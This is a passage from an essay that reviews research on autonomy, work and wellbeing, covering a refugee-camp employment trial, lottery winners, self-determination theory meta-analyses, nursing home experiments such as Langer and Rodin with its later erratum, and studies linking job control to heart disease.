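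Upbringing may explain some of the difference. Coburn and Tarte (1976), in *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, raised eight rats in either bare or enriched surroundings for 39 days, then moved them to boxes where they could eat freely or press a lever for food. The rats from bare surroundings soon learned to press the lever and went on preferring food they had earned, while those from enriched surroundings never learned to press it. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that pressing a lever for food appeals most to animals that have had little else to do.

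Having to make an effort may still benefit people later. Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, reviews research on animals and people and proposes that when hard work is rewarded, the feeling of effort becomes less unpleasant, and that this carries over to other tasks. On this theory, people who had never needed to try would find effort more unpleasant than others do, though they might be content until something required it.

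Zoos come closer than any experiment to providing for animals throughout their lives. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits of living in zoos across mammals* (Tidière et al., 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of more than 50 mammal species and found that zoo animals generally lived longer in 84% of them. The gain was smaller in long-lived species than in short-lived ones, which lose many animals to predators, disease and competition in the wild.

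Elephants are an exception. In *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, Clubb and colleagues (2008) found that female African elephants born in European zoos had a median lifespan of about 17 years, compared with 56 in Kenya's Amboseli National Park when deaths caused by people are excluded. Zoo-born Asian elephants also died much younger than elephants that haul logs in Myanmar's timber industry, which have little freedom themselves. Zoo elephants differ from both groups in diet, exercise and company, so lack of control may have little to do with their early deaths. A long life also doesn't show that animals of other species are content.

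### Work and cash in a refugee camp

The best human evidence comes from the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, whose residents fled mass violence in Myanmar. Aid agencies supply rations, formal employment is illegal, and restrictions on movement make informal work hard to reach. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 745 adults there, about 30% of them women. At the start, 78% had at least mild depression on a standard questionnaire, and men spent about two and a half hours a day completely idle.

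The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, to one of three conditions for eight weeks. In the work group, people recorded what 15 neighbours were doing, four times a day, by marking sheets of pictures. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average, and paid 450 taka (about $5.30) a week. That was enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume in a week. The cash group received the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the control group answered the survey for 50 taka.

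The table shows how much better each group did than the control group at the end, in standard deviations. Positive numbers are improvements, including for depression and stress.

| Outcome | Work | Cash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Social contact | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 |
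| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |

In the control group, 84% of refugees had at least mild depression, and the share was ten percentage points lower among workers. Work reduced depression by almost as much as the difference at the start of the trial between refugees who had lost someone close in the violence and those who had not. Workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, although the job required neither reading nor mathematics. This makes it less likely that workers reported less depression only to please the interviewers. Cash had little effect on most outcomes, but it raised life satisfaction about as much as work did.

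After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers another week of work. About 70% were willing to do it unpaid, and 55% still chose unpaid work when the alternative was a short survey paying 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had in savings. In the abstract of the published article, Hussam and colleagues put the share who would give up cash to work unpaid at 66%. By either figure, most workers wanted something from the job besides money.

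Hussam and colleagues then tested several explanations. Workers' wellbeing fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since they had last worked, so the benefit did not come simply from the status of having a job. The two groups spent their money and time in similar ways. People who had been more idle at the start did not gain more, which counts against relief from boredom as the explanation. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference.

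The clearest possible explanation for the improvement was how people ranked their own value to their families. Workers ranked themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than cash recipients did. This gap came mostly from men, whose ranking rose with work and fell with cash, while women's rose slightly with both. The results for depression showed a similar pattern. These differences between the sexes could be due to chance. The researchers also did not vary usefulness at random, so they could not establish that it caused the improvement.

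On most measures the cash group did about as well as the control group or slightly better, so the trial does not show that free money is harmful. All three groups were living on rations. The participants also knew about the three conditions and watched a tablet assign them at random, so some in the cash group may have been disappointed to miss out on a job. The job was light, public and part-time, with a kind employer, and it lasted two months. Six weeks after it ended, the workers still reported better wellbeing and less stress than the control group, but this is little evidence of how they would feel after years of the same work.

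The workers' sense of control rose even though the researchers decided what they did, on which days and at what hours. This may be partly because their pay depended on their work, whereas the cash group only had to answer a few questions. But that cannot explain why so many of the workers were willing to keep working without pay.

### Lottery winners

Lottery winners also receive money without earning it, but they can spend it as they like and keep their jobs if they want to. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, found that 22 winners of large prizes were not reliably happier than 22 other people. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

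Better evidence comes from a Swedish study, *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), which surveyed lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players who had won little or nothing, and the difference did not fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Similarly, cash in the camps improved people's judgement of their lives but had little effect on their depression.

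Unearned money evidently does not ruin people's lives, even over decades, but few of these lottery winners stopped being useful to anyone. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini et al., 2017) found that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize. A winner of a million kronor would typically earn about 10,000 kronor less a year, so most winners kept working much as before.

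### Effort, usefulness and choice

Usefulness fits the trial better than effort does, particularly for men, since the same money did more for how they saw their own standing when they had worked for it. Effort alone is probably not what people miss when others provide for them. Most rats take free food when they can get it, and the refugees could have invented a tiring task of their own but did not, so working for somebody made the difference. However, the researchers had designed the job for an experiment and told the workers that the data would help aid organisations, so believing that one is useful may be enough, at least for eight weeks.

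The effect of choice is harder to assess. The refugees benefited from a job that offered almost no choice, so other things can also improve a provided-for life. The lottery studies show that people with unearned income can have lasting satisfaction, but the winners mostly kept working and could still decide whether to change jobs, move house or refuse the prize. These studies therefore cannot show how satisfied the winners would be if someone else made those decisions for them.

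## Autonomy as a psychological need

Self-determination theory predicts that people who live by someone else's decisions will be worse off if they feel controlled, no matter how well others provide for them. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed the theory from experiments in the 1970s on why people do things for their own sake. It now guides a large body of research on autonomy and wellbeing.

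### Three needs

According to self-determination theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is acting willingly, competence is feeling effective at what one does, and relatedness is feeling close to people who matter. *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (Ding and Kuvaas, 2025) collects passages in which Deci, Ryan and others compare these needs to the body's needs for oxygen, water and food. Each need is necessary on its own, so close relationships cannot make up for a lack of autonomy. Deci and Ryan deny that power and possessions are needs in this sense, because many people are psychologically healthy without much of either.

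A psychological need also affects wellbeing whether or not people want it met. Someone who says she would happily let others run her life should still suffer if she feels controlled. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth*, describe some support for this from students in the United States, Belgium, China and Peru. Feeling autonomous was associated with greater wellbeing regardless of how much autonomy the students wanted.

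The theory distinguishes between a need that goes unmet (low satisfaction) and one that someone actively blocks (frustration). A clerk whose job involves few decisions has low autonomy satisfaction. If her manager also reads her messages and threatens her over small mistakes, she experiences autonomy frustration. The theory predicts that low satisfaction mainly deprives people of benefits such as energy and enjoyment, while frustration causes harm such as depression and burnout. On this view, people who have little to decide but nobody pressuring them might become listless without becoming distressed.

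### From coerced to willing

Psychologists in this tradition also sort motives by how willingly a person acts. The table applies their categories to a patient whose surgeon has prescribed exercises after a hip operation.

| Motive | Why she does the exercises |
|---|---|
| None | She sees no point in them and mostly doesn't |
| External | The nurse will scold her if she skips them |
| Introjected | She would feel ashamed of herself for skipping them |
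| Identified | She wants to walk again and thinks they will help |
| Integrated | Staying active fits everything else she cares about |
| Intrinsic | She enjoys them |

In the theory, external and introjected motives are controlled, while identified, integrated and intrinsic motives are autonomous. The patient can therefore act autonomously even though the exercises were the surgeon's idea and she finds them dull. *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 meta-analyses of research on the theory, including one that tested the order of these motives, from external to intrinsic, with more than 200,000 people. Motives close together in the order tended to occur together more than distant ones did, as the theory predicts, but people's answers did not separate integrated from identified motives.

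### Willing reliance on a helper

Suppose an elderly man with failing eyesight asks his daughter to pay his bills. She tells him what she is paying, and he thinks she does it better than he could. By the theory's definition, he relies on her autonomously. His neighbour's son does the same job equally well, but took his father's bank card without asking and loses his temper when his father wants to see a statement. The neighbour goes along with it to avoid a quarrel. The two men are equally dependent, but the theory predicts that only the neighbour will suffer from the arrangement. A third man with poor eyesight might pay every bill himself because he would be ashamed to ask for help, in which case he is independent but his motive is controlled.

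One of the meta-analyses that Ryan and colleagues reviewed was designed to separate autonomy from independence in research on parenting, and covered 211 reports and about 93,000 participants. Children whose parents supported their autonomy had higher wellbeing (r = 0.28). In studies that mixed support for autonomy with encouragement of independence, the average correlation was not reliably different, but its confidence interval was wider. Ryan and colleagues infer that encouraging independence benefits children less predictably. The wider interval is weak evidence for the distinction, because it can simply mean that the studies were few or varied. The results also suggested that psychological control, such as making a child feel guilty, may be more harmful than rules about behaviour.

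If the theory is right, a benevolent guardian would frustrate people's autonomy by threatening, pressing or shaming them. Being more capable than they are, or making most of the decisions, would not be enough on its own. The guardian could also make a restriction feel less controlling by giving a reason, offering some choice within the rule, or acknowledging that people dislike it. A meta-analysis of 23 experiments found that giving people a reason for a task made them feel more autonomous (r = 0.20) and value the task more (r = 0.16), but also made them feel slightly less competent (r = −0.10). A guardian that did everything better than people could might leave them with nothing they felt competent at, even if it explained each decision well.

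Self-determination theory defines autonomy by what people experience. If a daughter secretly made permanent an arrangement her father believed was temporary, the theory would predict no loss of autonomy until he found out.

### Correlations with wellbeing

Most of the evidence is correlational. In the meta-analyses that Ryan and colleagues reviewed, people who felt more autonomous had more positive emotions (r = 0.39) and fewer negative ones (r = −0.30). One meta-analysis of nearly 13,000 people found a correlation of 0.46 between autonomy and subjective wellbeing, with no reliable difference between East Asian and Western samples. Feeling autonomous was also associated with less depression in older people (r = −0.27) and less burnout in athletes (r = −0.50). Contrary to the theory, autonomy had no relation to negative feelings among people who were exercising (r = 0.03).

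Competence often correlated with wellbeing at least as strongly as autonomy did. It had a stronger correlation with positive emotions (0.45) and with positive feelings during exercise (0.52, compared with 0.25 for autonomy), and a stronger negative correlation with depression among older people (−0.37). These differences give no reason to single out autonomy as the need most at risk in a managed life. They also don't show that competence matters more, because researchers may measure it better.

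When Ryan and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had pooled the studies on need frustration and ill-being. Vite and colleagues have since done so for schoolchildren, using 90 reports. Their measures of wellbeing included life satisfaction, happiness and vitality, and those of ill-being included depression, anxiety and burnout.

| Child's experience | Correlation with wellbeing | Correlation with ill-being |
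|---|---|---|
| Autonomy satisfaction | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| Autonomy frustration | −0.25 | 0.34 |

Satisfaction was more closely related to wellbeing, and frustration to ill-being, as the theory predicts. The wording of the questionnaires could produce some of this pattern, because a child who readily agrees with cheerful statements will score high on both satisfaction and wellbeing. Low satisfaction also went with more ill-being, so merely having few occasions for autonomy may also be harmful. The true correlations are probably somewhat smaller than these, because nearly all the reports were published and the spread of results suggested that weak findings had often gone unpublished.

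The largest recent analysis of adults, Hagger and Star's *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes* (2026), pooled 192 studies of 93,552 employees. Employees with autonomous motives were more engaged and satisfied, performed better and had higher wellbeing, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.49. They were also less likely to be burned out or to leave.

Controlled motives were less harmful than Hagger and Star expected. Employees who worked for pay or to avoid guilt were, on average, no less satisfied or engaged than others, and their wellbeing was no lower. Those who worked for external reasons tended to have slightly more burnout (r = 0.12), while those who worked out of guilt or pride tended to have slightly less. Having to do something may therefore do little harm if people also have their own good reasons to do it.

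Hagger and Star also analysed the three needs together to see what each contributed after controlling for the other two. Employees who felt autonomous were more likely to enjoy their work, but only competence reliably predicted whether they considered it worthwhile. Similarly, in the refugee trial, a job with almost no choice improved people's sense of their own worth.

Hagger and Star do not draw causal conclusions, because all 192 studies were correlational and 157 of them questioned employees only once. Autonomy may make employees happier, but cheerful employees may also rate the same manager more favorably, and managers may give more freedom to people who are already doing well.

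### Experiments on choice

Experiments can separate these explanations, and the simplest way to raise autonomy is to give people a choice. *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, by Patall, Cooper and Robinson, pooled 41 studies that gave people choices. In a typical experiment from 1978, some participants chose three puzzles out of six, while the experimenters picked three for the others. Those who chose their own puzzles spent more of their free time on puzzles afterwards.

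The table gives the pooled effects as correlations and as approximate differences between the groups in standard deviations.

| Outcome | r | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Effort | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Preference for a challenge | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| Later learning | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The figure for challenge comes from only three studies. Overall, choice makes people somewhat keener on a task but hardly affects what they learn from it. These outcomes don't include wellbeing, although people who enjoy their tasks more throughout the day would presumably have better days.

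The effect of choice was larger in yoked experiments, in which participants without a choice got whatever a choosing participant had picked. But yoking is a weaker control here than in the shock experiments, because the person who picked a puzzle may like it more than the person who was assigned it, whereas two dogs suffer alike from the same shock. Some of the benefit of choosing may therefore come from getting what one prefers, which a guardian who knew people's tastes could also provide.

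Choices that were irrelevant to the task itself, such as the colour of a pen or the music to play during exercise, increased motivation more than choices between activities did. Preference cannot easily explain this result. Patall and colleagues suggested that these choices let people express who they are. The effect of choice was weaker for important choices that took a lot of effort. It was larger when the comparison group faced the most controlling conditions, so part of the apparent benefit of choice may be the harm of pressure. The experiments still show that people can benefit from choices that give them almost no power over their lives.

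Some studies found that autonomy did not help, or that it made performance worse. In one, students who could set their own pace studied for less time and did worse than students whose pace the experimenter set. In later preregistered experiments on learning physical skills, where the researchers committed in advance to a hypothesis and an analysis, giving learners choices made them feel more autonomous but did not make them learn better. These results weaken the claim that autonomy improves how people function in general. But autonomy could still improve wellbeing, since someone can enjoy a lesson more without learning more from it.

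### Experiments on rewards and support

Researchers have also tested autonomy by reducing it, usually with rewards. People do an interesting task, some of them for a reward, and researchers then observe how long they continue in their free time. Ryan and colleagues report a 1999 meta-analysis in which Deci and others found that people continued for less time if they had expected a tangible reward (r = −0.18). Unexpected rewards made no difference, and praise increased interest. Rewards that people received whether or not they did the task had no reliable effect.

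This result was controversial. In 1996, Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron had called the harm from rewards a myth, based on their own meta-analysis. Deci and others then found omitted results, misclassified conditions and recording errors in the meta-analysis. Eisenberger and his colleagues did not dispute these errors but still rejected Deci's theory.

If Deci and others are right, a guardian that provided for people unconditionally would reduce their interest in what they do only a little, while one that paid them to behave well might reduce it more. Most of the refugees were willing to continue unpaid after eight weeks of paid work, which seems to contradict this. But that trial had no unpaid group for comparison, so their interest might have been even stronger without the pay.

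Trials in health care come closer to measuring wellbeing. They typically train doctors or coaches to offer choices, explain their advice and avoid pressure. A meta-analysis of 73 experimental studies found small improvements in physical and psychological health by the end of such programmes. This is the theory's best causal evidence on this question, but the programmes usually supported competence and relatedness too, so the improvements cannot be credited to autonomy alone.

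### Overlapping questionnaires

A questionnaire about autonomy may partly measure wellbeing itself. In the surveys that Ding and Kuvaas analysed, employees showed intrinsic motivation by agreeing that they worked because they had fun doing their job. Such answers will obviously correlate with job satisfaction. Items about autonomy overlap less with satisfaction, but contented employees may still be more inclined to agree that they feel free to work in the way they think best. The problem is worse when the outcome is a eudaimonia score that counts autonomy as part of wellbeing.

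Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping content and shared methods can affect the size of correlations. However, Ding and Kuvaas found that employees' answers fitted a model with separate needs, motives and forms of wellbeing better than models that merged them. This shows that the scales measure different things, but a good mood could still affect how people answer them.

Autonomy correlates less strongly with outcomes that do not depend on how people feel when they fill in a form, though strong correlations with these outcomes would be better evidence. In a meta-analysis of 36 studies of parenting, support for autonomy had a correlation of 0.38 with children's psychological health and only 0.11 with their academic achievement. Parents may affect their children's mood more than their grades, but shared mood and overlapping questions would produce the same difference, and it is not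 possible to tell from these studies how much of it is due to these two factors.

Measuring people more than once helps show which came first. Three studies in Canadian and Swedish schools found that intrinsic motivation predicted later achievement, so good grades cannot fully explain the motivation. Even with repeated surveys, something lasting, such as a cheerful temperament or a supportive family, could still cause both.

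### Is autonomy necessary?

Even a large causal effect of autonomy on happiness would not show that autonomy is a need in Deci and Ryan's sense. Sunshine might make most people happier, but many people are happy without much of it. Ding and Kuvaas therefore used necessary condition analysis, which tests whether anyone is very happy with little autonomy. It plots each person's autonomy and happiness on a graph and measures how much of the graph is empty in the corner where such people would appear.

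The resulting score, d, is 0 when that corner has no empty space and rises towards 1 as the empty space grows. Researchers often treat 0.1 as the smallest value that matters in practice. Ding and Kuvaas analysed data from two groups of full-time employees. The 550 in Germany answered all the questions at once, while the 417 in Britain and the United States reported their needs two weeks before they reported the outcomes.

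| Outcome | d for autonomy, Germany | d for autonomy, Britain and US |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Vigour at work | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Hardly anyone with low autonomy at work was full of energy there or greatly enjoyed the job, but moderate autonomy was enough for some people. In the German sample, the most intrinsically motivated employees all scored at least 3 for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5.

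The evidence for life satisfaction is much weaker, because both figures depend on removing one person from the data. With everyone included, d was 0.07 in Germany, which could easily be chance, and exactly 0 in the British and American sample. A d of 0 means that someone had both the lowest autonomy and the highest life satisfaction in the sample. Ding and Kuvaas report the results both ways and defend the removals by arguing that a need may be necessary for almost everyone rather than for everyone. That claim is reasonable, but weaker than the comparison with oxygen, which everyone needs to live.

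An employee who was content despite having little autonomy at work may also have had plenty of it outside work, which the survey did not measure. All the employees could go home in the evening and look for another job, so even the lowest scorers had far more control over their lives than people in custody. The survey therefore cannot show whether someone could be satisfied with a life that other people ran entirely.

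## Choice, health and survival in nursing homes

Nursing homes come closer than workplaces to a life without personal control. Staff often decide when residents eat, wash and go to bed, and most residents cannot go home in the evening. In the 1970s, psychologists gave some residents more say over their days and recorded how their mood, activity and health changed. The most famous of these experiments seemed to show that old people live longer if they make their own choices and look after a houseplant. Few people noticed when the psychologists who ran it later corrected the calculation on which that result depended.

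### The Connecticut experiment

Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that nursing home residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing to decide, and that some of this frailty might be reversible. They chose two floors of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, because the residents were similar, and left out people who were bedridden or could not communicate. They assigned the treatments to the floors by lot. The 47 residents on the fourth floor got more responsibility, and the 44 on the second floor were the comparison group.

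The home's administrator gave a talk on each floor. Residents on the fourth floor heard that they were responsible for themselves and should decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. They could choose a plant, if they wanted one, and look after it. The home was showing a film on two nights the following week, and they could pick a night or not go at all. Residents on the second floor heard that the staff were responsible for making them happy. A nurse handed each of them a plant, which the nurses would water, and the staff would tell them which night to see the film.

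Both floors got plants and a film, but differed in who made the decisions. This resembles a yoked design, except that the talks also differed in tone, since telling residents that the administrator trusted them to run their own lives complimented them as well as giving them a choice.

An interviewer questioned residents a week before the talks and three weeks after them, and nurses on each floor rated the residents in their care. According to *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, a record in the World Database of Happiness, average happiness on an eight-point scale rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, though only 45 of the 91 residents answered. The nurses' ratings differed much more between the two floors. They judged that 93% of fourth-floor residents had improved overall, whereas 71% of second-floor residents had become more debilitated. More fourth-floor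 residents went to the film, and ten of them entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, compared with one resident from the second floor.

The main weakness is that Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors rather than individual residents, so any other difference between the floors could explain the results. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, suggests kinder staff, more sunshine, or fitter residents on the upper floor. Death rates can differ between wards without any experiment. *Mortality in nursing home residents*, which followed 690 people in Norwegian homes, found that residents of larger wards were more likely to die, probably because many of the small wards were specialised units.

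### Deaths over the next 18 months

The two psychologists returned 18 months later. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more favourably, and 7 of these 47 residents (15%) had died, compared with 13 of 44 (30%) on the second floor. In their 1977 follow-up report, the psychologists reported a z-score of 3.14 for the difference in death rates. A z-score is a difference divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance. If the treatment had no effect, a z-score at least this far from zero would occur about twice in 1,000 experiments.

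The published deaths do not produce that score. The usual test first works out the death rate for both floors together, then uses it to estimate the standard error:

combined death rate = (7 + 13) / (47 + 44) = 0.2198

standard error = √(0.2198 × 0.7802 × (1/47 + 1/44)) = 0.0869

z = (0.2955 − 0.1489) / 0.0869 = 1.69

Chance alone would produce a z-score at least as far from zero as 1.69 about 9% of the time, so the result is not significant at the conventional 5% level. In a 1978 erratum, the journal corrected the score from 3.14 to 1.73, called the result "only marginally significant" and advised interpreting it more cautiously. The small difference between 1.69 and 1.73 probably comes from rounding or a slightly different formula.

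The difference in death rates was about 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points in favour of the comparison group to 32 points in favour of the other group. If one more person had died on the fourth floor and one fewer on the second, the z-score would have fallen from 1.69 to 1.2. Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the test treats the 91 residents as if the researchers had assigned each of them separately. If the floors accounted for just 2% of the variation in who died, the standard correction for studying people in groups would also reduce the original z-score to about 1.2.

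The clinical psychologist James Coyne considers any effect on mortality in such a small study likely to be spurious, and says that the erratum removed the effect anyway. Hall goes further and concludes that there was no true effect. That doesn't follow, because the confidence interval includes both a large reduction in deaths and no reduction, so the experiment is too weak to settle whether choice prolongs life.

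According to McKnight's, a trade publication for the care industry, Coyne also describes the experiment as typical of the flashy psychology of the 1970s, with few participants and loose controls, and admits to having done similar work. Coyne also suggests that plants and pets may help residents by changing health-related behaviour. For example, a resident who walks across the room each morning to water a plant gets some exercise, which might benefit her even if a nurse had ordered her to do it.

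Few researchers seem to know about the erratum. McKnight's reports that Coyne counted 848 citations of the study and six of the correction. In *Psych science* (2014), an email discussion among psychology teachers, Stuart McKelvie reported regularly teaching both papers and seeing no reason to doubt the difference in death rates. After rereading them, McKelvie still saw no serious errors, and noted that the raters had not known which treatment residents received and that the result had surprised the researchers. Another member of the group then posted a link to the erratum.

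### Visits that residents could schedule

Richard Schulz assigned residents to groups individually, which avoided the problem of assigning them by floor. In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976), Schulz had college students visit people in a retirement home over about two months. One group decided when their student came and for how long. A second group could not decide but knew the schedule in advance, and a third received visits without warning. These three groups got a similar amount of company, while a fourth got no visits.

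Residents who controlled the visits were healthier, happier and more active at the end than those who had surprise visits or none. But residents who only knew the schedule did about as well as those who set it. The benefit therefore seems to have come from predictability, which control usually brings, as in the experiments on shock. Schulz had only about ten residents in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate extra benefit of control. Still, it suggests that a home could provide some of the benefits of control by keeping to a timetable and telling residents what it is.

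Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study ended. *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978) reports no lasting benefit to health or zest for life. The residents who had controlled or predicted their visits declined steeply, while the others remained fairly stable.

Giving people control and then withdrawing it may therefore be harmful. Losing a visitor cannot fully explain the decline, because the residents who had surprise visits also lost their visitors and did not decline in the same way. But the residents who declined had also improved the most during the visits, so they had more gains to lose, and a few serious illnesses could change the average of such small groups. Residents who could look forward to the visits may also have valued them more, which would make losing them worse.

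Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the two experiments had different results because residents explained their improvement differently. In Connecticut, the administrator told residents they could look after themselves, and nobody took the responsibility away after three weeks. Schulz's residents had good reason to credit the students for theirs, and the students then left. This fits the revised theory of helplessness, in which it matters how people explain events. It seems at odds with the experiments in which earlier control protected rats against later stress, but those rats had learned to stop something painful, whereas the residents had controlled a pleasant event and then lost it.

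### Bird feeders in Ohio

Both groups in the Connecticut experiment heard a talk, so it could not show whether responsibility had helped the fourth floor or the talk about staff responsibility had harmed the second. *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, another record in the World Database of Happiness, summarises an experiment with 40 nursing home residents in Ohio that added a group with no talk. One group heard that they should care for themselves and make their own decisions, and got responsibility for a bird feeder at their window, with instructions to tell the staff when the food ran low. A second group heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility, and a third received no message.

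The table shows average happiness two weeks before the messages and three weeks after them. Residents rated themselves on a 7-point scale, and staff rated them on a 10-point scale.

| Group | Residents' ratings, before and after | Staff ratings, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and bird feeder | 4.07, 5.42 | 5.86, 7.43 |
| Staff responsibility | 3.61, 3.69 | 4.92, 5.84 |
| No message | 3.83, 3.67 | 4.50, 6.25 |

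Residents with a bird feeder reported being much happier, while the other two groups hardly changed. Being told that staff would take responsibility apparently did no harm over three weeks, perhaps because residents already assumed it. This makes it more likely that the Connecticut residents also gained from responsibility, and that the talk given on the second floor did not make residents there worse off.

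Staff ratings, however, rose by 1.57 points in the responsibility group and by 1.75 in the group that had no message, so staff saw no special benefit from the bird feeders. Residents may have felt better in ways that staff couldn't see. They may also have given cheerful answers because the head administrator had just encouraged them and given them a present. The experiment also can't separate the effect of responsibility from the pleasure of watching birds, since the other groups did not get feeders.

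### Later evidence from care homes

Many later studies measured how much autonomy residents felt they had. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*, pooled 18 of them and found that residents who felt more autonomous had higher wellbeing (r = 0.33, 95% interval 0.27 to 0.39). Across eight studies, those who felt controlled had lower wellbeing (r = −0.16, 95% interval −0.27 to −0.06). The correlation between autonomy and wellbeing is about the same size as in other groups, so autonomy does not seem to become less important in old age.

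The figure of 0.33 covers more than autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues followed self-determination theory in counting the satisfaction of all three psychological needs as an experience of autonomy, so many of the results also include how competent residents felt and how close they were to other people. A resident with a good friend could score higher without making any more decisions.

Being controlled was linked to lower psychological wellbeing (r = −0.28) but had almost no relation to physical wellbeing (r = 0.02). Residents whose needs were blocked, or who saw no point in what they did, had lower wellbeing, but those who acted for rewards or to avoid trouble did not. The link also appeared to be stronger for men, and the estimate for an all-female group was roughly zero. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from comparing eight studies, six of them from France, with different proportions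 of women. There were also statistical signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

Bradshaw and colleagues stress that all these figures are correlations. A depressed resident may feel controlled by the same routine that her neighbour finds reassuring, and staff may give more freedom to residents who are healthier and easier to look after. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials, too few to pool. One programme that supported residents' autonomy reduced anxiety, and the other made residents more physically active.

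The residents said they wanted to choose their food and bedtime, and wanted staff to knock before coming in. They objected to rules that applied to everyone regardless of ability, and to staff who informed their children but not them. But they did not want to do everything themselves. Some had gladly given up cooking, and one said of being dependent, "that is a feeling of safety". Residents who felt more autonomous were also more willing to rely on staff (r = 0.39), so autonomy and dependence can evidently increase together.

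Moilanen, Kangasniemi and colleagues (2020) reviewed 46 studies in *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* and found similar variety. In a German survey of 560 residents, people chose when to take part in decisions and when to leave them to others. Dutch residents considered close relationships more important than either autonomy or competence. Moving into an institution does not always reduce choice. In a comparison of 214 residents with 44 people receiving care at home, the residents seemed to have more choice. Someone who lives at home but depends on a helper's half-hour visit each morning may have little say over when she gets up or washes.

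*Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings* (Andresen and Puggaard, 2008) describes a Danish trial that tested whether homes could increase residents' feeling of autonomy. Researchers assigned residents to two groups by lot within each of nine homes, so that differences between homes would affect both groups equally. For 12 weeks, 28 residents followed programmes of activities based on what they said they most wanted to do, while 22 received their usual care. The people who tested the residents did not know who was in which group.

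Moilanen and colleagues conclude that individual support can enable residents' autonomy. The trial's design is much stronger than that of the Connecticut study, but its scope is narrower. It measured how much autonomy residents felt they had, so an improvement would not in itself show that they were happier or healthier. The programme also gave residents extra activity and attention. The researchers had calculated that the wider Nordic study, which included this trial, needed 60 people in each group, but the Danish part had 50 in total. Only 9 of the 105 homes invited took part, and these may have been unusually keen on giving residents choices.

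Homes can also reduce residents' control unintentionally, because it is often quicker to do things for people than to wait for them. Dannefer, Kelley and Okunade (2026), in *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, retell how the nurse and researcher Janet Gelein was spoon-feeding a resident, Emily, and wondered if she could feed herself. Gelein guided Emily's hand with the spoon a few times, then put some pudding in front of her. Emily ate all of it by herself. The staff and management replied that they already knew this but didn't have time. Emily may not have reported any distress about being fed, but a resident who is always fed could eventually lose the ability to eat unaided.

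Dannefer and colleagues also describe a reform in an American home that let residents decide when to get up, what to have for breakfast and whom to sit with. Deaths, infections and falls dropped dramatically afterwards. These outcomes are harder to influence with an encouraging talk than a happiness score is, but the evidence is a before-and-after comparison of one home that made many changes. One of these changes let residents keep their rooms when their health worsened, which spared them the upheaval of moving to another unit and kept them with staff who knew them. If healthier people moved in during the same period, death rates would have fallen even without the reform.

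### Control and mortality in large cohorts

Cohort studies follow thousands of people for years, which avoids the problem of small samples, but illness and poverty can reduce people's control long before anyone measures it. Wolinsky, Callahan and colleagues (1992), in *The risk of nursing home placement and subsequent death among older adults*, followed 5,151 older Americans for four years. Those who felt they had little control over their future health were more likely to enter a nursing home. Some residents who feel powerless may therefore have felt that way before they arrived, and their sense that they had little control over their health may have been accurate.

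The best-known evidence comes from the Whitehall II study of 10,308 London civil servants, which measured control over work, such as having a say in how to do a task. In *Low Job Control and Risk of Coronary Heart Disease in Whitehall II*, Bosma, Marmot and colleagues (1997) compared people with little control and people with a lot, as measured on two occasions three years apart. The odds of developing heart disease were 1.93 times as high for people who had little control both times as for those who had a lot both times (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.77). If 5 in 100 people with high control developed heart disease, about 9 in 100 people with low control would.

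A gloomy temperament is unlikely to explain the whole association, because people also had a higher risk when personnel managers, rather than the workers themselves, rated their jobs as low in control. Income is harder to rule out, because senior civil servants had higher pay and better housing as well as more control. Bosma and colleagues found that adjusting for employment grade did not remove the association, but people in the same grade can differ in savings, debts and childhood poverty, and the jobs with the least control may also be the least secure.

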